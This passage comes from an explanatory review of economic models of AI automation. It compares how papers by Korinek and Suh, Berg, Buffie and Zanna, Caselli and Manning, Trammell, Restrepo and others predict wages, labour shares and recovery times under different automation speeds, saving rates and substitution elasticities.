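When automation proceeds at less than 9% a year, the pace of automation limits growth, so faster automation means faster wage growth. Above 9%, capital limits growth. Faster automation then no longer makes output grow faster, but it still crowds workers into fewer tasks, so wage growth declines, reaching zero at 18%. Wages grow fastest at 9%, which is also the lowest rate at which the labour share goes to zero.

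For automation speeds between 9% and 18%, Korinek and Suh's text differs from their table and puts the long-run labour share at one, meaning that workers would receive all income. This contradicts their own growth rates. At 12% automation, output grows by 18% a year and the wage by 12%, so the labour share halves about every twelve years. The mistake seems to come from the appendix, which goes through three possible paths for the balance between capital and labour. The appendix rules out the path with a labour share of one and concludes that capital's share tends to one in this range.

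No corrected version seems to have appeared. *AGI Scenarios*, the copy on the website of the research organisation GovAI, has the same sentence. The National Bureau of Economic Research version has a reworded abstract, which states that wages may rise forever "if automation proceeds sufficiently slowly" but does not mention the labour share. In May 2026, RePEc's page on Donghyun Suh listed *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* as a 2024 working paper with no journal version. The slip does not affect the wage results.

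The 18% limit also depends on a high saving rate. Korinek and Suh's households plan ahead and raise their saving from 21.5% of output to 56% as the return to capital goes up. Solow's households would keep saving 21.5%, which would lower the limit sA − δ from 18% a year to 0.8%. Wages grow fastest when automation runs at half the limit, and even 1% a year would now be too fast. In the model, the wage then stays within about a tenth of its starting level for two centuries before falling slowly towards the floor. The limit is 5% with a saving rate of 30%, and 10% with a rate of 40%. No large economy has ever saved 56% of its output for long, so the limits that matter in practice are probably closer to the lower figures. All of these calculations hold A constant, though, and ordinary technical progress would raise the limit.

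### Four simulated transitions

Korinek and Suh simulate the model under four assumptions about automation. Every simulation starts from the same economy, with households that plan ahead and automation as the only source of growth.

In the business-as-usual scenario, firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate Korinek and Suh assumed rather than estimated from data. Much as in the recent past, output grows by about 2% a year, wages and capital income rise together, and the labour share falls slightly.

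In the baseline scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. Output then grows by 18% a year, and a worker earns no more than one unit of capital does. With these parameters, the wage falls from 1.40 at the start to 0.5, a drop of 64%.

If full automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. Growth also takes off sooner, because labour stops being scarce sooner. Wages fall equally far in both scenarios, since the wage floor depends only on A.

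In the last scenario, machines take over most tasks within a few years, but people keep doing some indefinitely, perhaps because laws or customs reserve those tasks for them. Wages collapse much as they do in the 5-year scenario. But capital keeps growing, and around year 9 there is enough of it to make labour scarce again. Wages then rise above the floor and continue to grow.

The wage leaves the floor in year 9. The old wage was almost three times as high as the floor, so workers get it back only later. How soon the wage leaves the floor depends on how fast capital builds up. If the burst of automation leaves 5% of tasks to people, labour is scarce again once there are 19 units of capital per worker, about four times the starting amount. That takes roughly eight years at the 18% growth of Korinek and Suh's high-saving economy, but would take about 75 years if households went on saving 21.5%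 of output.

Workers in these simulations are all alike. In an extension, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how complex a task they can do. Those whose limit is below the automation threshold earn only A, while the others share the remaining tasks and can earn much more. Wages can then collapse for one group after another, starting with the workers who have the lowest limits, and the average wage may keep rising while a growing number of people earn only A.

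### How low is the floor?

An assumption about machines largely determines the 64% fall. Trammell objects that the low wage under full automation depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold fixed, and the same objection applies here.

The task model arbitrarily assumes that one unit of capital does the work of one person. A unit of capital costs one unit of output to make, and a worker earns 1.40 a year, so equipment worth about eight and a half months of pay can replace a person in any task as soon as that task can be automated. The data on output, capital and the labour share give no reason to choose this ratio over another.

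If the equipment instead costs more, we can adjust the value of A and the fraction of tasks automated today, which nobody observes directly, so that the model still gives the same output, capital stock, wage and labour share of 66%.

| Cost of the machines that replace one person, in years of wages | Tasks automated at the start | Wage after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Korinek and Suh) | 61% | −64% |
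| 1.4 | 52% | −47% |
| 2.9 | 44% | −26% |
| 6.3 (break-even) | 34% | no change |

All four rows fit today's economy equally well, but the final wage ranges from no change to a loss of nearly two thirds. So the size of the collapse in the simulations is not evidence about how far wages would fall. This objection does not undermine the rest of the model. In every row, workers stop gaining from new capital once the tasks reserved for them run out, and the labour share goes to zero as capital accumulates.

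### Scarce resources and deliberate delay

So far, people could build as much capital as they were willing to save for. Korinek and Suh also try a version in which production needs a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10% of income. Capital then has diminishing returns even when machines do all the work, so households stop adding to it at some point. Automation continues and eventually outpaces capital accumulation, however slow it is and however long the tail of human tasks. In the business-as-usual scenario, where automation proceeds at 1% a year, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The wage settles at the lowest return households will accept for holding capital, which is 0.14 with these parameters, far below the floor of 0.5 in the version without the fixed resource.

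This is the paper's most pessimistic result, and it comes from the scenario that otherwise looks harmless. Trammell thinks natural resources are currently a weak constraint, because only a relatively small share of output goes to pay for them. The simulation also leaves out progress in finding or saving resources. Korinek and Suh expect AI to speed up research as well, which would raise A and therefore the wage floor, but they have no model that includes both effects.

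A government could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh calculate the path that maximises wage growth when machines would otherwise be able to do every task after 20 years. For the first 14 years the government does nothing, because technology advances more slowly than the ideal speed. After that, it limits automation to 9% of the remaining human tasks a year, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced. Even at 9% a year, the labour share tends to zero, although wages grow rapidly.

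### When work produces the data that automates it

Korinek and Suh take the speed of automation as given, and the hopeful scenarios require it to be slow enough. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) make the speed depend on the economy itself. AI systems learn from data about how people do a task, and doing the task generates that data. A law firm's old cases, for example, can train a system that drafts documents for new ones. Each task has its own stock of data, which never wears out. The productivity of capital in a task rises with this stock raised to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1, so more data always helps, but by less and less. Firms use capital in a task as soon as it is cheaper than labour.

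The wage follows the same equation as before, in which output growth raises wages and crowding lowers them. If tasks are complements, producing more output requires more of every task, including those that machines still do poorly. Workers do these tasks, and their work produces data that improves the machines until they can take the tasks over, which Farboodi and colleagues describe as labour training its own replacement. In the long run, crowding exactly cancels the productivity gains, so wages rise for a while and then stagnate.

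In most models of automation, complementarity between tasks protects workers, at least until the human tasks run out, but in this model it hurts them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, exceeds 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how much machines learn from data, capital concentrates in the few tasks that already have plenty of data. Some tasks then stay human forever and wages grow without limit. The simulations use η = 0.2, so σ would have to exceed 5, ten times the value that Korinek and Suh use.

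Even this exception disappears if what a machine learns in one task helps it in others. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the economy then moves towards full automation whatever the elasticity, as long as every task receives some data from every other, directly or through a chain of tasks in between. Computer scientists disagree about how far AI systems carry over skills in this way. Farboodi and colleagues also assume a link between data and productivity. They take the finding that a language model's errors shrink as a power of the amount of its training data, and treat productivity in a job as the inverse of those errors. They themselves call this a substantial assumption.

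With a fixed amount of capital, the last stretch of automation is very slow. For η = 0.2, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so each halving takes fifteen times as long as all the time before it. People keep these tasks because capital could do them but is too expensive to use.

Capital accumulation removes this delay. In an appendix, Farboodi and colleagues replace households that plan their saving with Solow's fixed saving rate. They prove that if all tasks are alike, output grows without bound within a finite time at any saving rate that stays above zero, and that automation is complete by then. More capital produces more output, which produces more data, which makes all capital more productive, so the growth rate keeps rising. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth instead settles at a constant rate because capital does not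 become more productive as it accumulates.

The simulations with Solow-style saving use a rate of only 2% of output, with 1% of capital wearing out each period. If all tasks are alike, output in this economy is

Y = L + D^η K

where D is the stock of data in each task and the units are such that a worker alone produces 1. Capital, labour and data all start at 1, so output is 2 and the labour share is one half. After 50 periods, the equations give output of about 40 and a labour share of about 2.5%. The wage is 1 throughout. A saving rate ten times lower than Solow-type examples usually assume is still enough to make the economy twenty times larger, and none of the gain reaches workers through their pay.

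Infinite output is not a realistic forecast, since scarce land, energy or minerals would stop the explosion, as they stop capital accumulation in Korinek and Suh's extension. Wages stop rising, but they do not fall below their old level when tasks are all alike, and they can level off above it when tasks differ. Farboodi and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed. They suggest that people would have an advantage in newly invented tasks, about which no data exists yet, but only until machines had learned from data on how people do them.

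## How long do wages stay below their old level?

How long wages stay below their old level depends on how fast the equipment that people use grows compared with the robots that replace them, and both take firms time to build. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) simulate this year by year in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* In their main model, wages fall, then recover and end up higher than before, but they warn that the recovery "can easily take generations".

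### Robots beside ordinary capital

The model has two stocks of capital. One is traditional capital, which consists of buildings and conventional machines. The other is robots, which in this model include computers and AI. People and robots again both supply labour services, which combine with traditional capital to produce output.

The results depend on two elasticities of substitution. The robot–labour elasticity measures how easily robots can replace people, and the capital–labour elasticity measures how easily traditional capital can replace labour services. In the earlier model of full automation, the robot–labour elasticity was infinite and the capital–labour elasticity was 1. Berg and colleagues set the capital–labour elasticity at 0.5, because recent estimates from company data are close to that, and try robot–labour elasticities from 2.5 upwards.

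In the model, workers spend everything they earn and only capitalists save, so a fall in wages does not reduce investment. This assumption about saving is closer to the truth than that of Sachs and colleagues, whose workers do all the saving, because most regular wage earners in the United States live from one pay cheque to the next.

Changing the stock of either kind of capital quickly incurs an extra expense, called an adjustment cost. In the model, expanding traditional capital by 10% within one year costs an additional 10% of the value of the whole stock. For robots the additional cost is 20%, on the assumption that a new technology is harder to install than another copy of an existing plant. Capitalists also dislike large swings in their own spending, so total investment rises only gradually, and for a while more investment in robots means less investment in traditional capital.

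At the start, workers receive 61% of income, owners of traditional capital 35% and owners of robots 4%. The economy does not grow until robots improve, so the pre-automation wage is also what workers would have earned without the improvement.

### When the wage falls at once

Suppose robots improve overnight, before any new capital can be built. The supply of labour services from people and robots increases, so each unit has less traditional capital to work with and is worth less. With a traditional capital share of 0.35 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between that capital and labour services, each 1% increase in labour services lowers the value of a unit by 0.35/0.5, or 0.7%. But human work also becomes scarcer relative to robot work, which raises its value because the two are imperfect substitutes. With an elasticity of 2.5 between them, the same 1% increase raises the wage by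 1/2.5, or 0.4%. On net, the wage falls by 0.3%.

More generally, the wage falls at once if

robot–labour elasticity > capital–labour elasticity / traditional capital's share of income

which here means an elasticity above 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4. The threshold of 3 that Yango derives is the same condition with a capital–labour elasticity of 1 and a capital share of one third. Much of Yango's optimism about wages therefore rests on the Cobb-Douglas form. If buildings and machines are poorer substitutes for labour than that form implies, even moderately good robots lower the wage.

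The wage falls only slightly at first because there are few robots. If they become 20% better, labour services increase by about 1% and the wage falls by about 0.3%. Most of the fall comes later, as a result of the kinds of capital that capitalists choose to build.

### Twenty years of lower wages

In the first scenario, the robot–labour elasticity is 2.5 and robot productivity rises by 200%. A tenth of the improvement arrives immediately and nine tenths within fifteen years.

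Robots now yield a higher return than buildings and conventional machines, so capitalists buy robots, which compete with workers, and leave some worn-out traditional capital unreplaced. After five years, the traditional stock is 4% smaller. This decline alone lowers the wage by almost 3%, since the wage moves by 0.7% for each 1% change in traditional capital.

The diversion is temporary because, as robots multiply, the buildings and machines they use become more profitable, and investment in them picks up. Traditional capital regains its starting level in year 14, but the wage is still lower then because many more robots now use the same equipment. The wage returns to its old level only in year 20. Output grows throughout, and capital's share of income rises from 39% to 43% in the first ten years.

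In the long run, output and traditional capital are 71% higher, there are almost nine times as many robots, and the wage is 24% higher. Because the wage rises less than output, the labour share drops from 61% to 44%. Berg and colleagues also ran this scenario with traditional capital held at its original level. Output then rises by only 21%, and the wage ends up 11% below its original level.

The wage recovers because capitalists keep investing until the return on capital before depreciation is back at its old level of 11%. Once capital earns no more than before, the gain from better robots has to go to workers. The recovery requires much more saving, because investment to replace worn-out capital rises from about 18% of output to about 25%. The extra saving is possible because a growing share of income goes to the people who save.

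If the same equations used Solow's fixed saving rate, here 18%, traditional capital would settle at about its original level, output would rise by 15%, and the wage would stay permanently 6% below its old level. Wage recovery therefore depends on who saves as well as on the technology.

Berg and colleagues also calculate that, over the whole path, capitalists gain the equivalent of 23.7% of initial consumption and workers lose the equivalent of 1.05%. Workers lose overall despite the higher wage at the end because the model discounts the future at 6% a year, so a gain in year 20 counts for less than a third of the same gain today. If workers discount at 8 to 10%, their loss is about 2%. Output is higher in every year, so a tax on capitalists' gains could make up for the lost wages. The tax would take about a third of those gains over the twenty years and peak at 2.7% of output in year six.

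### If robots can do only some of the work

Economists optimistic about automation would object that robots rarely compete with people in every task. In a second version of the model, robots compete with people for about half of all work, measured by pay. The other half is a task that only people do, using traditional capital. Workers can move freely between the two.

This does not shorten the slump. With the capital–labour elasticity of 0.5 applied to the human task as well, wages stay below their old level for 27 years instead of 20, and they end 19% higher instead of 24%. Displaced workers crowd into the human task, where additional people add little unless they also have more equipment. Robots also raise output by less, which attracts less traditional capital. The labour share falls to about 50%. (The paper's own table has 58%, which does not fit its figures for output and wages.)

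Workers do slightly better than in the first version if people and traditional capital replace each other more easily in the human task. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, workers' loss over the whole path is 0.6% of consumption. Wages would rise from the start only if the elasticity were about 1.2 or more, well above what Berg and colleagues consider plausible.

The results are worse for some workers if people cannot switch tasks. In a third version, robots replace only low-skilled workers and make skilled workers more productive. Low-skilled pay drops by 26 to 56%, and the equations give little reason to expect it ever to recover. Skilled pay rises by 56 to 157%, and the average wage rises in the long run. *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016), a magazine article, describes "50 miserable years" in which low-skilled pay falls by 40%.

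A fourth version adds a sector that robots cannot enter, such as home nursing or the arts. Prices and employment in this sector respond to higher incomes, as optimists expect, but the low-skilled wage still falls in almost every run. It rises only when improvements in robots are small and the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour is fairly low, and then by just a few percent.

### Why easier substitution means a deeper fall and a larger gain

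A high elasticity of substitution between robots and labour makes the wage slump worse in two ways. Human work gains little value from becoming scarcer, because robots do almost the same thing. Capitalists also respond to better robots by investing more in them, which diverts more money from traditional capital.

In the long run, a higher robot–labour elasticity helps wages. If robots replace people easily, a given improvement in robots adds more to total labour services, which makes traditional capital more profitable and attracts more of it. For small improvements, the long-run percentage rise in output equals the percentage rise in the wage times the robot–labour elasticity. The labour share therefore falls most in economies where the wage eventually rises most.

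Berg and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a doubling of robot productivity in the version with a human task. With an elasticity of 2, the wage falls by 0.8% at worst and ends 6.7% higher. With an elasticity of 10, it falls by 21.8% and ends 52.8% higher.

The larger gain also comes later. Suppose the shortage of traditional capital has made each unit of labour services worth 10% less. Scarcer human work can make up for this only once labour services per person reach 1.3 times their old level if the elasticity is 2.5, 2.9 times if it is 10, and more than 8 times if it is 20. Traditional capital is also growing, but it has to be spread across all these robots.

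The table shows how the depth and length of the slump vary in the version with a human task.

| Assumptions | Largest fall, elasticity 2.5 | Years below old wage | Largest fall, elasticity 5 | Years below old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5.3% | 27 | 20.6% | 38 |
| Capital–labour elasticity of 1 | no fall | 0 | 14.8% | 51 |
| Both kinds of capital slow to expand | 4.8% | 33 | 20.0% | 46 |
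| Both kinds of capital quick to expand | 7.9% | 21 | 36.0% | 24 |
| Most favourable combination | 1.4% | 12 | 15.6% | 24 |

In the runs where wages fall, the shortest slump lasts 12 years, and it occurs only when several parameters take favourable values together. Most slumps last between 20 and 50 years. Faster investment shortens the slump but deepens it, because capitalists can also move out of traditional capital faster.

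Much longer slumps are possible if robots are very close substitutes for workers. With an elasticity of 10 and robots that improve by 50%, wages stay below their old level for 142 years. With an elasticity of 20, a 20% improvement immediately raises robot investment from 1.8% to 6.2% of output, and the wage is still 1% below its old level after 283 years.

If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage never recovers. In Berg and colleagues' model, the wage falls permanently by 13.4% when robot productivity rises to about 1.7 times the break-even level. The wage formula for full automation gives a fall of 16%. The difference comes from the higher adjustment cost of robots, which leaves the economy with fewer of them. Output keeps growing, by about 1% a year with these values, and the labour share tends to zero.

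Wages eventually recover if the elasticity of substitution is 20, but never do if it is infinite. The recovery would take so long, though, that nobody alive when automation begins would notice the difference.

### What later research has changed

In 2018 nobody had estimated the robot–labour elasticity, so the values were guesses. *Searching for Wage Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2024), by the same team and two more co-authors, uses American data for 1967 to 2020 to estimate an elasticity of 2.54 between low-skilled labour and computers, software and communications equipment. This elasticity has risen since the 1990s. The estimate is almost exactly the value in the twenty-year scenario, which looked like the optimistic end of the range in 2018.

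The data behind the estimate leave out industrial robots, and Berg and colleagues call the equipment they do include a poor proxy for robots. They also expect future machines to replace people more easily, which would make an estimate from past data too low.

They estimated the elasticity between traditional capital and labour services at 0.36, below the 0.5 they had assumed. The lower value makes a fall in low-skilled wages more likely. In the 2024 model, which separates skilled from low-skilled workers, more robots reduce the demand for low-skilled labour if the robot–labour elasticity exceeds about 0.5. The estimated robot–labour elasticity is about five times that threshold.

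In the 2024 model, skilled workers now also save alongside capitalists, and only the poorest 40% of households spend everything they earn. Capitalists can borrow abroad, so they can add robots without necessarily having fewer buildings. The two capital stocks no longer have separate adjustment costs, because investors divide a single stock between robots and traditional capital so that both earn the same return. Foreign borrowing should reduce the diversion of investment and shorten the slump. But the 2024 paper studies tax cuts, infrastructure and education rather than a sudden improvement in robots, so it gives no figure to replace the twenty years.

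Later work has also questioned the assumption that workers move freely between tasks. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) uses American data on how often people change occupation. Automation over the past four decades was slow enough for these changes to absorb about two thirds of the shift in labour demand. If AI caused automation on the same scale by 2030, changes of occupation would offset only about a third of the relative wage loss.

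### Three ways for wages to recover

Wages can recover because workers get more equipment, because some tasks remain human, or because the whole economy becomes more productive.

More equipment ends the wage slump in the 2018 model, but only if saving rises and robots are imperfect substitutes for workers. Hoon also finds that investment in factory buildings and other slow-adjusting structures raises wages, even if robots are perfect substitutes. But owners of new capital can put it into robots instead, and they have more reason to do so as robots improve. In the 2024 paper, for example, a corporate tax cut that raises all wages by 4% in the Cobb-Douglas model raises low-skilled wages by only 0.7% if the robot–labour elasticity is 5, because much of the additional capital goes into robots.

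Reserving some tasks for people can let wages recover even if machines are perfect substitutes in every other task. Korinek and Suh call jobs that a society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples. In their simulated burst of automation, the wage rises off the floor around year 9, but it needs more capital to return to its old level. If automation takes over all but a fixed share of tasks at once, their equations give the following figures for the low and high saving rates in their simulations.

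| Share of tasks left to people | Capital per worker needed for the old wage (4.6 at the start) | Years needed if households save 21.5% of output | Years needed if they save 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 28 | 3 |
| 10% | 16 | 68 | 6 |
| 5% | 33 | 125 | 10 |

At ordinary saving rates, nostalgic jobs protect people already in the workforce only if they make up a substantial share of all work.

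Producing the machines may also require human labour. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn no more than the price of the AI services that do the same work, so their pay falls as AI improves. If AI production needs these workers, they can all eventually move into it, and their pay stops falling. Otherwise, their pay falls indefinitely.

General productivity growth can return wages to their old level even if machines can do everything, but it does so slowly. In the full-automation model, the wage rises only in proportion to total factor productivity. If robots eight times as productive as break-even have halved the wage, productivity has to double to restore it, which takes about 70 years at 1% a year. Without robots, the same productivity growth would have raised the wage to 2.8 times its old level by then.

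A smaller initial fall takes less time to undo. If robots are only twice as productive as break-even, the wage falls by 21% and recovers in 23 years with growth of 1% a year. All these figures assume that robots don't improve after they arrive. In the same model, robots that improve by 1.5% a year cancel half of the wage growth, so a wage that has halved takes about 140 years to recover. If robots improve by 3% a year, the wage never recovers.

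Ordinary growth makes a bigger difference if robots are imperfect substitutes for workers, as in the 2018 simulations, which include no other growth. In those simulations, the wage usually reaches its lowest point between years 10 and 15. If wages would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, ten years of growth would add 16%, far more than the 5% fall in the base case with an elasticity of 2.5. Pay would then rise more slowly but not fall. With an elasticity of 5, the 21% fall would cancel about fifteen years of growth.

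Hoon distinguishes robots that do a person's job from robots that make a person more productive at it, such as software that searches medical databases for a doctor or machines that help older workers lift heavy loads. Adopting robots that help workers may lower the wage at first, because they too take capital that would otherwise go into conventional machinery. The wage then rises steadily as the economy accumulates more of them, even without any other technical progress. In Hoon's analysis, cheaper capital goods also lead some workers to move from production into developing new products, which eventually puts wages on a rising path.

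## When do wages rise even though the labour share falls?

In Berg and colleagues' main model, wages recover because capitalists keep investing until capital earns its old return again. Caselli and Manning prove more generally that, in any competitive economy with one kind of output, better technology raises the average wage if the return to capital goes back to its old level. This holds even if the new technology only takes work away from people and the labour share falls sharply.

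### When capital returns to its old price

The proof is short. Output F depends on labour L, capital K and the state of technology. Each unit of capital costs firms the interest rate r plus the rate of wear δ, and workers receive what is left:

wL = F − (r + δ)K

Suppose technology improves a little and firms respond by using more capital. They had already chosen K so that the last unit added exactly r + δ to output, so the additional capital adds as much to F as it costs. The two changes cancel, which leaves

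L × (rise in the wage) = extra output from the old inputs

and this is positive for any improvement. If the interest rate rises too, workers lose K times the rise, and the wage falls when that loss is larger than the extra output.

Whether the wage rises depends heavily on how much capital responds. Suppose machines take over one more percent of all tasks, at half of what the workers cost, in the Cobb-Douglas economy with a labour share of two thirds. The labour share falls from 66.7% to 65.7% in every row of the table, but the wage does not move in the same direction in every row.

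| | Capital | Output | Rental rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new capital | no change | +0.7% | +3.7% | −0.8% |
| Long run, households save a fixed share of income | +1.0% | +1.0% | +3.0% | −0.5% |
| Long run, rental rate back at its old level | +5.7% | +2.6% | no change | +1.1% |

In the earlier calculation, automating one more task lowers the wage at first unless the machine costs less than about 22% as much as the worker. Once capital has built up under Solow's saving rule, the threshold rises to about 37%. If the rental rate returns to its old level, any cost saving is enough to raise the wage. But investors then have to supply almost six times as much new capital as Solow's households would, so this result depends on how much more people invest when the return rises.

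With several kinds of goods and workers, the result is weaker. Caselli and Manning show that at least one type of worker must gain, and that the average wage rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show that their relative price has fallen. If workers can also move freely between occupations, relative wages stay fixed and all workers gain. Caselli and Manning think free movement is a fair approximation over long periods, because the numbers of people in different occupations have changed enormously while relative wages have changed little. It is a poorer approximation over the few years that a rapid wave of automation might take.

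Caselli and Manning also construct an example, which they say is not meant to be plausible, to show that the average wage can fall at a constant interest rate if machines become more expensive. Some workers make machines and others make consumer goods, and technology improves only in consumer goods, where it makes capital more useful. Suppose the interest rate is 5% a year, machines wear out at 5% a year, and capital's share in machine-making is one third. If the new technology raises the output of consumer goods by 5% and capital's share there from a third to a half, machines become 58% more expensive. Wages rise by 58% for workers who make machines and fall by 21% for those who make consumer goods, and the average wage falls by 8%.

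Capital accumulation can also change technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, starts from the standard result that more capital raises the wage if technology stays the same. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, 10% more capital raises it by 3%. But more capital also makes it more profitable to develop machines that replace people. If the extra 10% leads machines to take over slightly more than 2% of all tasks without reducing production costs, the wage gain disappears. If they take over more tasks than that, still without reducing costs, the wage falls.

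In Acemoglu's growth model, wages rise in the long run because workers keep becoming more productive, but a higher saving rate leads to more automation, which lowers the wage at first and can slow its later growth. More capital can hurt workers if a separate supplier develops the technology or if firms' technology choices affect other firms, but not if each firm chooses its own technology without affecting others. Acemoglu's argument gives reason to doubt that saving more is always a safe remedy, but it does not refute Caselli and Manning, who ask what better technology does at a given interest rate.

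### When capital never becomes cheap again

The theorem fails in models of full automation because technology alone sets the rental rate, and the rate never goes back down. If robots are eight times as productive as they need to be to break even, the rate stays at four times its old level no matter how much capital people build. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, it starts at about 16% and ends at 50%.

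If investors were willing to supply any amount of capital at the old return, as the theorem assumes, they would never stop investing, so there would be no new steady state to compare with the old one. Caselli and Manning recognise this limit. They write that if robots were identical to people, labour would no longer be a fixed factor, and in a steady state both wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero. They call this total abundance and note that an economy could not get there instantly, so we would need a model of the transition to work out how workers fare on the way.

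The theorem and the pessimistic models are therefore consistent with each other. As investment continues, human work becomes scarce relative to capital, so the return on capital falls and the gains go to workers, unless robots can fill the shortage and keep the return high. If robots are very close but imperfect substitutes for workers, the wage gains may come too slowly to matter. In Berg and colleagues' simulations of this case, wages take centuries to recover.

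### Returns to scale and substitution

Trammell sorts the possible outcomes of full automation by how readily capital replaces labour and by what happens when both grow. Output is Y = F(AK, BL), where A and B measure how productive capital and labour are. Trammell assumes capital grows large and B stays fixed, so any gain in wages has to come from capital.

Full automation does not require capital and labour to be perfect substitutes. It is enough that output can grow without limit when only capital grows, and that a little capital can do what a worker does. Economists call the two inputs gross substitutes in this case, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is above one. Trammell's example is

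Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

which has an elasticity of 2 and is essentially the function that Solow used in 1956. If q is the ratio of effective capital AK to effective labour BL, then

- wage = B(1 + √q)
- rental rate = A(1 + 1/√q)
- labour share = 1/(1 + √q)

| Effective capital per unit of effective labour | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2B | 2A | 50% |
| 4 | 3B | 1.5A | 33% |
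| 100 | 11B | 1.1A | 9% |
| 10,000 | 101B | 1.01A | 1% |

Wages rise because human work still complements machine work a little, but the labour share falls because output grows faster than wages. Each time the wage doubles, the labour share halves. In the long run, the wage grows half as fast as capital.

Wages keep rising while the labour share falls only if capital keeps growing. As with the robot-only line, households in the Solow model keep capital growing forever only if A is at least 25%. If A is 10%, capital stops growing when effective capital is about three times effective labour. The wage then stays at 2.7B and the labour share at 37%.

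If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the effect of more capital on wages depends on returns to scale, meaning how output changes when both inputs grow in proportion. With constant returns, output is AK + BL and the wage is B, whatever the amount of capital. With increasing returns, as in Y = (AK + BL)², the wage is 2B(AK + BL), which rises with capital, as it would with a larger population. With decreasing returns, as in Y = √(AK + BL), the wage is B/(2√(AK + BL)), which falls as capital grows.

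| Returns to scale | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | could go either way | fall |
| Constant | rise | could go either way |
| Increasing | rise | rise |

Trammell argues that, with constant returns, workers need not lose anything when a robot can do their work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour can now produce a lot of valuable goods and its price rises. Many people expect wages to fall in this case because they reason from single industries, where pay does fall if robots flood in while the rest of the economy stays the same. For pay to fall across the whole economy, something else that production needs must be scarce.

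Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now. Scarce natural resources look like a weak constraint. The gains from specialisation, which would push towards increasing returns, also look small, because opening trade between similar countries does not raise output much in either.

### Different workers and different capital

An economy can sit in one of the favourable cells of this table and still have falling wages, because the table assumes one kind of worker and one kind of capital. Trammell's example with two kinds of workers is

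Y = (√(AK) + √(B₁L₁))² + B₂L₂

Only the first group complements capital. Suppose this group is a tenth of the workforce, and B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If effective capital per worker rises from 10 to 1,000, the first group's wage rises from 11 to 101 and the average wage from 2 to 11. The other nine tenths earn 1 throughout. Automation may have lowered their pay to that level, since B₂ does not depend on what they earned before.

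Different uses of capital can be just as harmful to wages. The robot-only production line has constant returns, and capital and labour are gross substitutes in it. According to the table, it should therefore raise wages, but it lowers them by drawing equipment away from workers. In a comment under the same post, Trammell suggests that this effect may justify more pessimism about wages than scarce resources do.

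Wages can rise even when capital moves away from workers. In Yango's model, better AI shifts investment out of ordinary capital, but the wage still rises as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is below the threshold given earlier. This result holds for different values of capital's share, households' preferences and how long the improvement lasts. But the AI improvement in these simulations fades over time, so they are weak evidence about the effects of permanent automation.

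### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo studies an economy in which wages exceed what people earned before computers while the labour share goes to zero. Computers can do every task, but some tasks require far more computation than others. The amount of computing power that replaces one worker in a given task is c. Total computing power is finite at any time but grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which likely includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth. Computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep pace with growing computing power. Some supplementary work may remain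 human forever.

If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A × (computing power + human work converted into computing power)

where A is now the output from one unit of computing power. A worker adds c units of computing power to the total and therefore earns A × c. People do best by choosing the task that computers find hardest to replicate. Supplementary work does not pay more than this, because firms would automate it if it did. The cap on pay does not rise as computing power grows, so income from growth goes to the owners of computers.

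The labour share can be no larger than the fraction of all computing power that comes from human work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would together perform about 10^26 to 10^28. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to eight-million-fold to match humanity's. Capacity was about 10^18 in 2007, and at the pace of growth since then this would take three or four decades. Restrepo's long-run figure for computing power is 10^54, which would make the labour share practically zero. A job may need far less computation than a brain performs, in which case the share would fall much earlier.

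Restrepo uses the argument above about a walled-off group of workers to prove that total wages never fall below their level in an economy with no computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers may not benefit from moving from there to full automation. Both claims are true in Korinek and Suh's example with strongly complementary tasks, where workers never earn less than they would without machines, but their wage falls 85% from its peak.

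Whether wages fall as automation proceeds depends on what holds it back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the computation, and total wages rise smoothly throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how. Wages then jump, and when computers take over the last task that a group of workers can do, that group's pay drops at once to the cost of the computation that replaces them.

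In a further version of the model, AI also does research, which raises wages. Restrepo concentrates on output, which grows faster than computing power because new knowledge makes every computer more productive. The same equation implies that new knowledge makes every worker more productive too. Suppose computing power grows by 30% a year and Restrepo's β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 3. Technology and wages then both grow by 10% a year, and output grows by 40%. The labour share still tends to zero, but wages grow without limit. Nobody knows the right value of β for AI research, and a higher value means slower wage growth.

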